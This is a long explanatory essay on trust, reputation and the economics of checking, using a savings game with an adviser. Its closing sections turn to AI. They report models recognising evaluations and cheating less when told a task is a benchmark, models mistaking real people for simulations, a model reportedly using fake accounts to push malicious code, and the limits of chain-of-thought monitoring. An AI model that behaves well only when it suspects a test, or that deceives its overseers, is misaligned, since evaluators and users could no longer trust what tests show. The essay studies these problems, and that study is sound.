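In the savings game, Alice can work out from the payoffs what a purely selfish adviser will do, but that only gives her a reason to decline, and both still end up with nothing.

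A long relationship can keep a selfish adviser honest, but only if nobody knows when it will end. Suppose Alice and the adviser know they can deal for exactly 20 years. In the last year, the adviser would have no future business to protect and would steal, so Alice would decline. Honesty in the 19th year therefore can't win the adviser another year of work, so the adviser would steal then too, and Alice would decline again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so they never deal, and each gives up 500 over the 20 years.

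The economist Reinhard Selten found the same pattern in a story about a chain store, which is the starting point of Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). The chain faces possible competitors in one town after another. A price war in the first town would cost it more than sharing the market, but might deter the others. But if everyone knows the chain's payoffs, they know it won't fight in the last town, where it has no one left to deter. By the same backward reasoning, it won't fight anywhere. Selten called this a paradox because most people would expect the chain to fight early on.

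The backward reasoning is fragile. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. Doubt about the other player's character can have the same effect.

### How doubt keeps a selfish adviser honest

Suppose Alice believes with probability *b* that the adviser is honest by nature and would never steal. Otherwise the adviser is selfish, values every year's income equally and knows what Alice believes. If she ever sees a theft, she will know that the adviser is selfish, and she will never come back.

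With one round left, a selfish adviser steals, so Alice should hire the adviser only if *b* is at least 0.8.

With two rounds left, a selfish adviser who steals at once gets 150 and nothing afterwards. One who waits gets 25 now and can steal 150 next year, for a total of 175, provided Alice comes back. If *b* is above 0.8, she will come back, so the adviser waits.

If *b* is below 0.8, the only stable solution is for a selfish adviser to steal with a probability between 0 and 1, such that one honest year raises Alice's belief to exactly 0.8. If selfish advisers were always honest in this round, Alice would learn nothing from an honest year and wouldn't come back. If they always stole, an honest year would prove good character, so a selfish adviser would gain by faking it.

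Let *p* be the overall chance of an honest year, whichever kind of adviser she has. Since a naturally honest adviser is always honest, Bayes' rule says that her belief after an honest year will be *b*/*p*. Setting this equal to 0.8 gives *p* = *b*/0.8. She should hire the adviser if *p* is at least 0.8, which means

*b* ≥ 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

With three rounds left, an honest year has to raise Alice's belief to 0.64, so *p* = *b*/0.64. She should hire if *b* is at least 0.8 × 0.64, or 0.512. Each extra round multiplies this minimum by 0.8, so with *k* rounds left she should trust the adviser if *b* ≥ 0.8ᵏ.

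| Rounds left | Belief in natural honesty that Alice needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 11 | 8.6% |
| 20 | 1.2% |

If Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that the adviser is honest by nature, she can hire the adviser whenever at least 11 years are left. Over 20 years, a selfish adviser is honest for the first nine and has about an 8% chance of stealing in the tenth. From then on, the overall chance of theft is 20% in every year that Alice hires the adviser, so she is indifferent between hiring and declining. In the formal solution, she hires with a probability of five in six, which is just high enough to make it worthwhile for a selfish adviser to delay stealing. If she declines once, she never hires the adviser again, because she has learned nothing new and, with fewer years left, she needs to be more confident that the adviser is honest by nature.

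The adviser shows restraint in the early years for entirely selfish reasons. Because Alice sees a 10% chance that the adviser is not selfish, a reputation for honesty is valuable, and the adviser protects it until too few years are left to make that worthwhile. If Alice were certain the adviser was selfish, *b* would be zero, which is below 0.8ᵏ however many rounds remain, so she would decline every time.

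Alice can therefore be worse off for knowing more. Suppose one adviser in ten is honest by nature, and she can use a perfect test to learn which kind she has before they start. An honest adviser would earn her 500 over 20 years, and she would turn a selfish one away, so with the test she gains 50 on average. Without it, she gains 25 in each of the first nine years, about 16 in the tenth and nothing on average afterwards, for a total of about 241.

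In a single deal, the test would help her. If nine advisers in ten are honest, it raises her average gain from 12.5 to 22.5, because she avoids the one who would steal. Over 20 years, the test still lets her avoid would-be thieves, but it removes their reason to behave well, which was worth more to her than avoiding them.

Even in the long series, the harm comes more from the adviser's certainty that Alice knows than from her knowledge itself. In one version of their model, Kreps and colleagues suppose that one player knows the other is selfish, but the selfish player isn't sure that the first knows. The selfish player keeps cooperating in the hope of deceiving the other, who plays along because the pretence is profitable. Cooperation can also continue when the doubt is about whether one player knows what the other knows, and so on through any number of layers.

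Kreps and colleagues studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same moment, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They supposed that one player might be following tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. Say each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating against a defector. If the chance of tit for tat is 10%, nobody defects while more than 73 rounds remain, provided the players avoid equilibria that are worse for someone and better for no one. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they therefore cooperate for at least 927,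 and possibly more because the limit is loose.

Some kinds of uncertainty don't sustain cooperation. Kreps and colleagues report that both players defect throughout if the only uncertainty is whether one of them enjoys mutual cooperation, while everyone knows that the other prefers to cheat. The selfish player is sure to defect in the last round, so even a friendly partner has no reason to cooperate then, and the same reasoning as before rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Alice avoids this problem because she has no way to cheat her adviser, so only the adviser's character matters.

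Doubt can also sustain bad behaviour. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store's rivals suspect that it might enjoy price wars. If they think there is a 10% chance of this, and would enter a town only if the chance of a price war were below a half, the rivals in all but the last three towns stay away. The chain therefore keeps the earlier towns to itself, even if it doesn't enjoy price wars.

### Borrowers and lenders in the laboratory

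Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested this reasoning with a lending game much like Alice's. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, reports that one borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how all the earlier loans had ended. The experimenters set the payments so that most borrowers earned the most by taking a loan and defaulting, but a few preferred to repay. They told everyone how common the borrowers who preferred to repay were.

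In theory, a selfish borrower should repay early on and default more and more often towards the end. After playing the eight-round game many times, participants roughly did this, but they repaid for longer and more often than the theory predicted. Camerer and Weigelt found that this was consistent with lenders already holding a "homemade" belief that there was a 17% chance, on top of the chance the experimenters had announced, that a borrower would prefer to repay. By Alice's rule, a belief of 17% would be just enough to begin an eight-round savings game, even if nobody had planted any honest advisers.

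Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got similar results with the same payoffs. But when they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed in a direction the theory didn't predict. The size of the homemade belief also didn't match the earlier estimate, so an unusually optimistic group of lenders can't explain the discrepancy.

The theory's predictions about such changes are peculiar, which may be part of the trouble. Suppose theft became worth 300 to the adviser instead of 150, while Alice's payoffs stayed the same. In theory, the beliefs she needs don't change, and in the last ten years she should hire the adviser more often, with a probability of 11 in 12 instead of 5 in 6. This is because a more tempted adviser needs a better chance of future work to be willing to wait. People might expect Alice to become more cautious instead, and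 few would work out the theory's prediction, with fewer wanting to act on it.

In the standard version of the theory, one missed payment proves that a borrower is selfish, although the cheque may have been lost in the post. Schmidt changed the theory so that every action could go wrong with a small probability, which allowed a lender to give a borrower with a good record the benefit of the doubt. He fitted several modified theories to data from both groups' experiments. Some explained the results well, but the amount of modification each needed varied between experiments. The theory seems better at describing the general pattern than at predicting numbers in a new setting.

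Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma is similarly mixed. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues and concluded that it appears to predict behaviour well. But in a similar experiment in 1996, Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross found that only about a quarter of individual players behaved consistently as though they were building a reputation. Some of the others may have liked cooperating, which would make the homemade belief in honest borrowers at least partly correct.

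### Parfit's hitchhiker

Doubt helps a selfish adviser who has many years to build a reputation, but in a single deal the adviser would do better if Alice could see an honest character at once.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in the desert at night. The only other driver nearby could take him home. Parfit has no money with him, so he promises a large reward on arrival. But he never does what he knows will be worse for him, and once he is home, paying will be worse for him. He also can't lie convincingly, so the driver sees that he won't pay and leaves him there.

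Parfit's traveller would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even at his own expense. An adviser whose character Alice could read perfectly would be in the same position. An honest adviser would earn 25, but a selfish one would earn nothing, because Alice would decline to hire someone she knew would steal the 150.

Knowing the traveller's disposition helps the driver predict whether he will pay, but knowing his financial incentives wouldn't. Once home, every traveller is richer if he doesn't pay, so a driver who considered only money would leave them all behind, including those who would have paid.

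Philosophers disagree about whether paying the driver would be rational. Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself into someone who keeps such promises, but that this didn't make it rational to keep them. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Parfit replied that people might also gain from being known to carry out terrible threats, even if doing so would kill them. If somebody ignored such a threat, carrying it out would be a disaster for everyone, and it seems odd to call that rational. Alice doesn't have to settle this dispute, because she needs to know only whether the adviser will be honest.

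### Gauthier's partly readable people

Few people are as easy to read as Parfit's traveller. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier asked whether honesty would still be worthwhile if others could read people's dispositions only some of the time. He compared two kinds of people. Conditional cooperators cooperate with anyone they expect to do the same. Exploiters cheat whenever it is profitable. (Gauthier called them constrained and straightforward maximisers.)

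Let cheating a cooperator be worth 1 and being cheated 0. Without cooperation, each person gets *u*, and with cooperation each gets *v*, which is larger than *u* but less than 1. A share *c* of the population are conditional cooperators. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *m*. When a conditional cooperator meets an exploiter, the exploiter cheats them with probability *e*. In all other cases, nobody cooperates.

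A conditional cooperator starts from *u*, gains *v* − *u* from each successful recognition and loses *u* each time an exploiter succeeds. On average, this comes to

*u* + *cm*(*v* − *u*) − (1 − *c*)*eu*.

An exploiter gains only by cheating a conditional cooperator, and gets

*u* + *ce*(1 − *u*)

on average. The conditional cooperator therefore does better when

*m*/*e* > [*c*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *c*)*u*] / [*c*(*v* − *u*)].

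The ratio on the left compares how often cooperators find each other with how often exploiters fool them. If *u* is 1/3, *v* is 2/3 and half the population are conditional cooperators, the right-hand side is (1/3 + 1/6)/(1/6), or 3, so cooperators must find each other more than three times as often as exploiters fool them.

Suppose cooperators recognise each other 80% of the time and exploiters succeed 20% of the time. The ratio of the two rates is 4, and conditional cooperators get 0.43 on average while exploiters get 0.40. If exploiters succeed 30% of the time instead, the ratio falls to 2.7, and cooperators get 0.42 while exploiters get 0.43.

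The required ratio also depends on how common cooperators are.

| Share who are conditional cooperators | Ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 90% | 2.1 |

Where cooperators are rare, they need to be very good judges of character, because they meet many exploiters and few other cooperators. A society where most people cheat may therefore stay that way, even though its members would be better off if most of them cooperated.

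If nobody could tell cooperators from exploiters, cooperators would have to cooperate with both equally often, so the ratio would be 1 and exploiters would win. With perfect information, *e* would be zero and cooperators would win however rare they were. But partial improvements in information can help either side. Learning to spot a false smile lowers *e*. A badge that only honest people are supposed to wear would help cooperators find each other, but it would also show exploiters whom to approach, and exploiters would soon want to wear it too.

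### What people do when others can see

Gauthier's calculation treats a person's disposition as fixed while others try to read it. But people often change what they do, or what they show, when they know someone is watching.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill objected to transparency on the grounds that people who know everything they write will become public may leave out whatever is sensitive. An employer, for example, may write a bland, uninformative reference. The public then has more documents but less reason to believe them. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) adds that transparency only puts material in the public domain, where people with little time or knowledge often can't understand or assess it. To judge whether someone is trustworthy, people need evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in a form they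 can use.

The philosopher Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, thinks O'Neill understates the problem. O'Neill says that experts keep making the same decisions and invent reasons for the public. Nguyen argues that they may also start making worse decisions, because they avoid anything they can't justify to outsiders. He gives the example of Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For years its ratings relied heavily on how little each charity spent on running costs, a measure that sounds sensible to a donor in a hurry. Charities competed for good ratings by cutting staff and equipment they needed to do their work.

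Nguyen makes a similar argument about groups whose members understand each other through shared experience. Those who run a support programme for gay and transgender people may know what its members need but be unable to explain it to an unsympathetic public. If they have to justify every decision in terms outsiders accept, they may drop some of their most useful work.

If Alice demands an explanation she can understand for every investment, theft becomes impossible, but the adviser also drops the more complicated investments, and her yearly gain falls from 25 to 15. Without explanations, she gains 125*p* − 100 on average, where *p* is again the chance that the adviser behaves honestly. This is more than 15 only if *p* is above 92%. If Alice is 85% sure that the adviser will behave honestly, she would therefore be right to demand explanations if she can get them, but also right to hire the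 adviser if she can't.

Nguyen doesn't want to abolish such demands, because corruption and bias also flourish in private. He thinks surveillance is most justified when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt and those watching them are careful and well-meaning. It is worst when skilled, decent people answer to overseers who are careless or know nothing about the work. Showing one's reasoning to other experts does less damage, since they can follow it. Alice might therefore do better to have another adviser review her investments than to insist on understanding them herself.

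### Curtains on the factory floor

Bernstein (2012), in *The Transparency Paradox*, found something similar at a factory in southern China that was then the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world. Managers could see across the whole floor, and workers wore hats colour-coded by job. Three Chinese-born students worked on the assembly lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

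Other workers soon taught the students two ways of doing each task, the official one for when a manager was near and a better one for the rest of the time. One trick for attaching barcode stickers was at least four times as fast as the approved method, and the suggestion boxes stayed empty. Some lines used more workers than the rules allowed and sent the extra ones away before an inspection. The boards beside the lines showed suspiciously perfect figures, and one student watched a worker write down 240 units for the hour without checking the count.

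Bernstein saw output drop when managers were watching. The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no financial reason to work faster or to hide how they did it. They told the students that explaining an improvement to managers took too much effort, and that managers tended to blame any problem on whoever had not followed the rules.

He had planned an experiment with more transparency, but changed his mind when a worker told one of the students that the workers could get much more done behind a curtain. The factory hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, and left 28 other line-shifts as they were. Over the following five months, average output behind the curtains was 240 working units an hour, up from 216. On the other lines it went from 219 to 218. Bernstein estimated the gain at between 15 and 25 units an hour, or roughly 7 to 12%, depending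 on the statistical model.

People sometimes work harder because they know they are in an experiment, but this probably doesn't explain the result. The night shift believed the curtains were for something the day shift was doing, and its output rose more than the day shift's. Workers attributed the improvement about equally to being able to fix temporary problems without waiting for an engineer, try out ideas before having to defend them, and avoid interruptions. However, only two physical lines had curtains, and both were in a factory where workers already wanted to do the job well. Workers who wanted to do less could have used the curtains to hide it.

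The curtains hid the workers' methods, but managers could still track each line's output and quality on their computers. The curtains also made it easier for workers on the same line to watch and learn from each other. Alice could do something similar by checking her balance every year and leaving the individual trades to the adviser. Checking only the results works well for phones because a faulty one usually shows up within hours. It works less well for savings because bad investments can look good for years and a dishonest adviser can invent the balance. O'Neill cites Bernard Madoff, who defrauded hundreds of people for almost two decades.

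### Trusting as not checking

Bernstein's workers were better off without observers because of what this let them do. Some philosophers think that not checking also matters for its own sake, since trust, as Baier describes it, means leaving some things to the other person. Someone who reads their partner's messages every night and finds nothing has learned that the partner is faithful, but most people would hesitate to call this trust. They would hesitate less if the person had seen the same messages by accident on a shared screen, and so knew just as much without having gone looking.

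Parents who leave their teenagers alone in the house for a weekend may choose not to check on them, even if they expect trouble. They hope that treating the teenagers as responsible will make them more responsible. Ringing the neighbours every few hours would give the parents better information, but it might undermine that effect.

Karen Jones adds that people who trust someone interpret the evidence in that person's favour, so they can overlook signs of betrayal that a stranger would notice. If Alice's adviser is late with a statement, she assumes the post is slow. Like Schmidt's forgiving lenders, this habit keeps small accidents from ending a good relationship, but it also protects dishonest advisers.

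Anyone who defines trust as an estimate of probability will find the objection to checking puzzling, since more evidence can only improve an estimate. They can agree that a check may offend people or change their behaviour, but they would treat these as ordinary drawbacks to weigh against the value of what Alice finds out.

### When only one side can see

Alice needs less trust if she knows a great deal about her adviser. But an adviser who knows a great deal about Alice gains power over her, and O'Neill observes that in many cases untrustworthy people have exploited this kind of imbalance.

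Suppose an adviser is honest, but half of all clients are only 90% sure of this and the other half are 82% sure. By the usual formula, the more confident clients will agree as long as they keep a little over 11 of the yearly profit of 50, while the others insist on 22. If the adviser can't tell them apart, the adviser should leave every client 22 and earn 28 from each. Leaving only 11 would earn 39 from each confident client but drive the others away, so the average would be less than 20 per client.

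An adviser who knows how confident each client is can offer 22 to the doubtful and just over 11 to the confident. If Alice is confident, her average gain, allowing for the chance of theft, falls from 9.8 to almost nothing. She is offered less because she trusts more, and she would have kept the difference if the adviser hadn't known how confident she was.

Parfit's traveller would face the same danger from a greedy driver. A driver who can tell from his face that he will keep his promise may also be able to tell how much he would promise. That driver would save his life but could demand everything he owns in return. The traveller would be safest with a driver who could tell whether he was sincere but not how desperate he was.

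In Gauthier's terms, conditional cooperators do badly if they are easy to read but poor at reading others. Exploiters can then find and fool them, while cooperators often fail to recognize each other, so the ratio of recognition to exploitation falls. Someone who reads others well but is hard to read can exploit them more easily.

It therefore matters who has to be open to whom. Jeremy Bentham wanted officials to work under constant public scrutiny because power corrupts. In that case openness gives ordinary people some control over those who rule them. Nguyen points out that the same demand often falls on the weaker side, as when a small humanities department has to justify itself to trustees who care only about profit. The trustees learn where to cut without the department learning anything useful about them.

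At the phone factory, the open floor and coloured hats let managers see everyone, but workers also used them to spot managers coming. They warned each other along the line, and by the time a visitor arrived, they had put their gloves back on and were following the official procedure. One worker told the students that they preferred managers to wear different colours, since otherwise nobody could prepare.

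## Checking another agent at a cost

Managers at the phone factory learned little because workers saw them coming. Alice may be able to check an AI adviser without warning it. If she has its program, she can run a copy on her own computer, give it imaginary savings to manage and see whether it steals them. She can learn what the adviser will do by watching a faithful copy, whereas she could only guess from its record or its payoffs. Running a copy takes time and expertise, so she has to decide whether the answer is worth the effort.

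Kovařík and colleagues designed the savings game to study this decision. In their version, the company behind the adviser shares some of its source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the adviser before she decides. They assume that the simulation is always right, and that the adviser either can't tell it is being simulated or can't react to that. Alice hands over her savings if the simulated adviser is honest and keeps them if it steals.

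If the company always supplied an honest adviser, every check would waste $7,000, and Alice would stop checking. The company could then make an extra $125,000 by supplying a thief. In the only stable arrangement in which they do business, Alice decides partly at random whether to check, and the company decides partly at random whether to supply an honest adviser or a thief.

### How often Alice checks

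Let *d* be the probability that the company supplies a thieving adviser. If Alice hires the adviser without checking, she gains on average

25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*.

If she checks, she earns 25 from an honest adviser, avoids a dishonest one, and pays 7 either way, which comes to

25(1 − *d*) − 7.

A check costs her 7 and saves her 100 if the adviser would have stolen. If a share *d* of advisers would steal, a check saves her 100*d* on average, so it is worth buying only if *d* is at least 7%.

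The company earns 25 from an honest adviser whether or not Alice checks, because she hires the adviser either way. It earns 150 from a thieving adviser if she doesn't check and nothing if she does. The company is indifferent between the two when she skips the check with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she checks with probability 5/6.

On average, Alice gains 16.25 and the company gains 25. Without the simulation, neither would gain anything. Alice still gets 8.75 less than the 25 she would earn with an adviser she knew to be honest. About 5.8 of that shortfall goes to programmers, 1.75 is profit she misses when the adviser turns out to be a thief, and the remaining 1.2 is stolen savings. Theft succeeds only if the adviser is a thief and Alice hasn't checked, which happens about once in 86 deals.

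This can work without anyone choosing at random. In a large market, for example, 7% of companies might sell advisers that steal, while five in six clients check their advisers. If the share of thieves dropped to 3%, a check would save 3 on average and still cost 7, so clients would stop checking. Theft would then become profitable and more companies would try it, so a few years without scandals are a poor reason to abolish audits in such a market.

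### What happens when checks get cheaper

If a check costs *c* thousand dollars, the same calculation gives *d* = *c*/100, and Alice's average gain is 25 − 1.25*c*.

| Cost of a check | Chance that the adviser is a thief | Chance that Alice checks | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 |
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 |
| $100 | 0.1% | 5/6 | $24,875 |

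Her gain reaches zero when a check costs $20,000, and above that price this equilibrium disappears. At $21,000, for example, checking is better than hiring blindly only if more than 21% of advisers are thieves, and better than staying at home only if fewer than 16% are. These conditions can't both hold, so she never buys the check.

Alice doesn't check more often when checks get cheaper, because how often she has to check depends on how much the company could gain by stealing. If theft were worth 300 instead of 150, she could skip only one check in 12. The price of a check instead affects how often the company steals, since a cheaper check is worthwhile even when theft is rarer. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, except at a finite number of prices where the equilibrium changes abruptly, a change in price doesn't affect the simulator's behaviour and changes the other player's linearly.

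The company earns 25 whenever checking costs less than $20,000. It therefore has a strong reason to share enough code to bring the cost below that level, but no financial reason to make checking any easier than that.

The old equilibrium, in which Alice declines, also remains. If she is nearly certain that the adviser will steal, she won't spend $7,000 to confirm it, and a company that nobody hires loses nothing by being dishonest. Checking and hiring only an honest adviser would bring her 25(1 − *d*) − 7 on average, which is no better than declining when *d* is at least 72%. At a price of $1,000, *d* would have to be at least 96%, so cheaper checks make mutual suspicion harder to sustain but don't rule it out.

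If Alice were paid even a dollar to check, she would always check, and the company would do best by being honest. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) doubt that this would work in practice, because someone paid to check will be tempted to do it carelessly and keep the money.

As the price of checking approaches zero, so does the chance of theft, yet Alice still hires one adviser in six without checking. Her confidence in those cases is assurance rather than trust, because it rests on the company knowing that she might have checked. She still has to trust the check itself. Kovařík and colleagues mention that the company could give her fake source code, or change the program after sharing it. If Alice thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the code is a decoy for a thief, even a free and perfect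 simulation leaves her confidence below her 80% threshold.

### Games in which checking does harm

The savings game suits simulation because Alice's doubt is the only obstacle to a deal. Kovařík and colleagues define a wider class, generalised trust games. A game belongs to this class if both players would be strictly better off than in any equilibrium of the original game when the simulated player could commit to one action in full view of the other. The savings game qualifies because an adviser that could visibly commit to honesty would earn both sides 25 instead of nothing.

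They prove that in every such game (leaving aside certain ties in the payoffs), allowing simulation at a low enough cost creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players than any they had before. In the proof, as in Alice's case, the simulated player mostly takes the action they would have committed to and occasionally deviates, while the simulator sometimes checks and sometimes goes along without checking. The theorem guarantees only that this equilibrium exists. The players still have to reach it, and a long history of suspicion could keep them in a worse one.

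Checking can also help when neither side wants to cheat. In the joint business, Alice and her friend each stayed out for fear that the other would stay out. If somebody paid Alice a little to look at her friend's decision before making her own, the friend could invest knowing that Alice would see it and invest too.

When one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. Suppose Alice and an opponent each pick a number from 1 to 10. The opponent pays her a dollar if the numbers match, and otherwise she pays the opponent a dollar. She loses 80 cents a round on average, but if she can simulate the opponent for free, she wins a dollar every round.

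Less obviously, simulation can hurt the person doing it. The payoffs in one of Kovařík and colleagues' games would fit two rival shops. Alice decides whether to expand, and her rival decides whether to build a small shop or a large one. Here are their profits, with Alice's first.

| | Rival builds small | Rival builds large |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays as she is | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice expands | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

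Whatever Alice does, the rival earns more from a small shop than from a large one. Alice knows this, so she expands and earns 2, while the rival earns 1. If she can look at the rival's plans for free, the rival can plan a large shop, expecting her to see it and decide not to expand. She then earns 1 and the rival earns 2. Alice would like to promise not to look, but once the plans exist she has reason to look, and the rival knows it.

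Easy simulation hurts both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. In another example, two people start a successful business that is worth 100 to each. One of them puts the profits in an account with a four-letter password. The other could try to guess it. A right guess would be worth 200 to the guesser, and a wrong one would mean prison, worth −999. Guessing is worthwhile only with at least a 92% chance of being right, and there are 456,976 possible passwords, so the money is safe. But a partner who could easily simulate the other choosing a password would learn it and take the money. Anyone who expected this would refuse to start the business.

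In some games, both sides profit only if simulation is neither free nor too expensive. Kovařík and colleagues construct one in which either player can walk away from a deal that is unfair to the simulator if she never simulates and to the other player if she always does. They also prove that we should not expect to find a simple method for determining whether simulation will help in any given game. People who want to make AI systems easier to inspect would therefore have to consider each kind of interaction separately.

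### An adviser that can toss a coin

So far Alice's simulation has predicted exactly what the adviser will do. But an adviser that uses randomness she can't predict might be honest in her simulation and steal the next day, even though its program hasn't changed. She can then learn at most how likely it is to steal. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues compare this to playing rock-paper-scissors against a robot that picks each throw with probability one third. A player who could predict the robot's random numbers would win every game, but knowing only the probabilities doesn't help.

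The sequel shows that this difference can ruin the deal. Suppose the company is about to supply an adviser that is always honest. If it instead supplied one that steals 1% of the time, Alice would still hire it after checking, because 99% is well above her threshold. The same is true of an adviser that steals 2% or 10% of the time. If the chance of honesty falls below 85.6%, she no longer earns back the $7,000 she spent on the check. But she has already spent that money when she sees the result, so she will still accept any adviser with at least an 80% chance of being honest.

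The company can therefore supply an adviser that is honest exactly 80% of the time, which earns the company 50 on average instead of 25. With this adviser, Alice breaks even before paying for the check and loses 7 after paying for it. She therefore stops checking, the company no longer has a reason to supply an adviser that is even 80% honest, and they are back where they began. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't help in any game where the simulated agent sees what the simulator has done before it acts. This includes Alice's game, because the adviser acts after she hands over her savings.

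The argument assumes that Alice always does what is best for her once she has seen the result of a check. If she could bind herself in advance to reject any adviser below 95%, the company would have to meet that standard to pass a check. At a price of $7,000, there would again be an equilibrium in which she checks most of the time and 7% of advisers are outright thieves, and she would gain about 10.4 on average. A regulator could set such a rule for her. But she would then have to turn down an adviser that is 90% honest, even though accepting it would benefit both her and the company.

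Alice can do without such a rule if she can trust the adviser a little. The sequel lets her use a more secure bank in a place with higher taxes, without the adviser knowing. Suppose that with this bank an honest adviser earns each side only 10, and a thief can take only 25 from her. If she knows the probability that the adviser is honest, she prefers full trust when it is above 83.3% and the secure bank when it is just below that. The company earns much more from full trust, so it no longer wants to lower that probability to 80%.

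If a check costs $2,000 and the savings game's other payoffs are unchanged, there is an equilibrium in which 92% of advisers are honest five times in six and the rest always steal. Alice sometimes checks and otherwise uses the secure bank without checking. She gains about 1.8 on average and the company about 19.6. If the adviser's behaviour were fully predictable, Alice would gain 22.5 and the company 25 with the same check. Being able to randomise therefore leaves the company worse off, even though it would randomise whenever it could.

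Unpredictability does help when cooperation depends on a secret. If a business partner draws the password at random, a simulation that can't predict the draw shows only that every password is equally likely, so the money is safe and the business can go ahead. The sequel identifies a class of games like this, in which both players do better when the simulation shows only probabilities.

### Whether the adviser can recognise a test

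All these results assume that the adviser can't tell a simulation from real work. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that this condition might become hard to meet as situations grew more complicated and AI systems more capable.

The savings game shows roughly how often an adviser can recognise a simulation before checking stops helping Alice. Suppose a thieving adviser recognises a simulation with probability *r* and behaves honestly in it, but always steals real money. Even if Alice checks every time, the thief passes with probability *r* and then takes 150, so theft earns 150*r* on average, against 25 for honesty. Theft is therefore more profitable if *r* is above 1/6, which means Alice catches fewer than five thieves in six. Above that point, the only equilibrium left is the one without any dealings, however cheap the check is.

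If *r* is 10%, the deal still goes ahead, but at a price of $7,000 she has to check 93% of the time instead of 83%, and slightly more advisers are thieves.

Current AI systems often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models, reported on this in December 2026. In 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

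Nobody can judge from this figure alone how far to trust the test. Suppose an adviser is honest whenever it suspects a test and steals otherwise. If it also suspects a test in 96% of real jobs, it is honest in 96% of them, and Alice gains 20 on average by hiring it. If it suspects a test in only half of real jobs, she loses 37.5 on average. A suspicious adviser is dangerous to her only if it can tell tests from real jobs and behaves differently when it suspects a test.

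cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates noticing a test from behaving differently because of it. Anthropic looks for signs inside its models that awareness of a test has shaped a real choice, and found strong ones in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But a model could respond to a suspected test by being more careful or less careful. cheema complains that the company offers little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

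A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

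If Alice's adviser stole at those rates, it would appear 93% honest in an announced test, and she would expect to gain 16.25. In real work it would be 66% honest, and she would lose 17.5 on average.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* studied how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved its results in opposite directions. Models that often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps.

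These findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added revealed that the benchmark measured behaviour, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to the test's purpose as much as to its existence. Either way, Alice can't correct for the problem by assuming that every test makes the adviser look better than it is. Some tests may make it look worse, and she might then reject an adviser she should have hired.

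A model can also mistake real life for a test. After an incident during AISI's own testing in July 2026, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the real people its actions affected were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models. An adviser that behaves well only when it thinks the money is real would be a poor choice even if it never tried to deceive anyone.

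When a newer model behaves better in a test, the reason could be better training or better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right for recent models. Alice had the same difficulty with the adviser who spent ten years under a strict law. She would need to compare how the adviser acts when it believes someone is checking with how it acts when it doesn't, because more tests of the same kind wouldn't settle the question.

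### Reading the adviser's reasoning

Alice might also find out why the adviser behaved well by reading its reasoning. Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. An adviser that wrote "this looks like a test, so I had better not touch the money" would have passed the test but revealed that it left the money alone because it suspected one. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw reading this reasoning as a rare opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave. They also warned that the method was imperfect and might not last, and they urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

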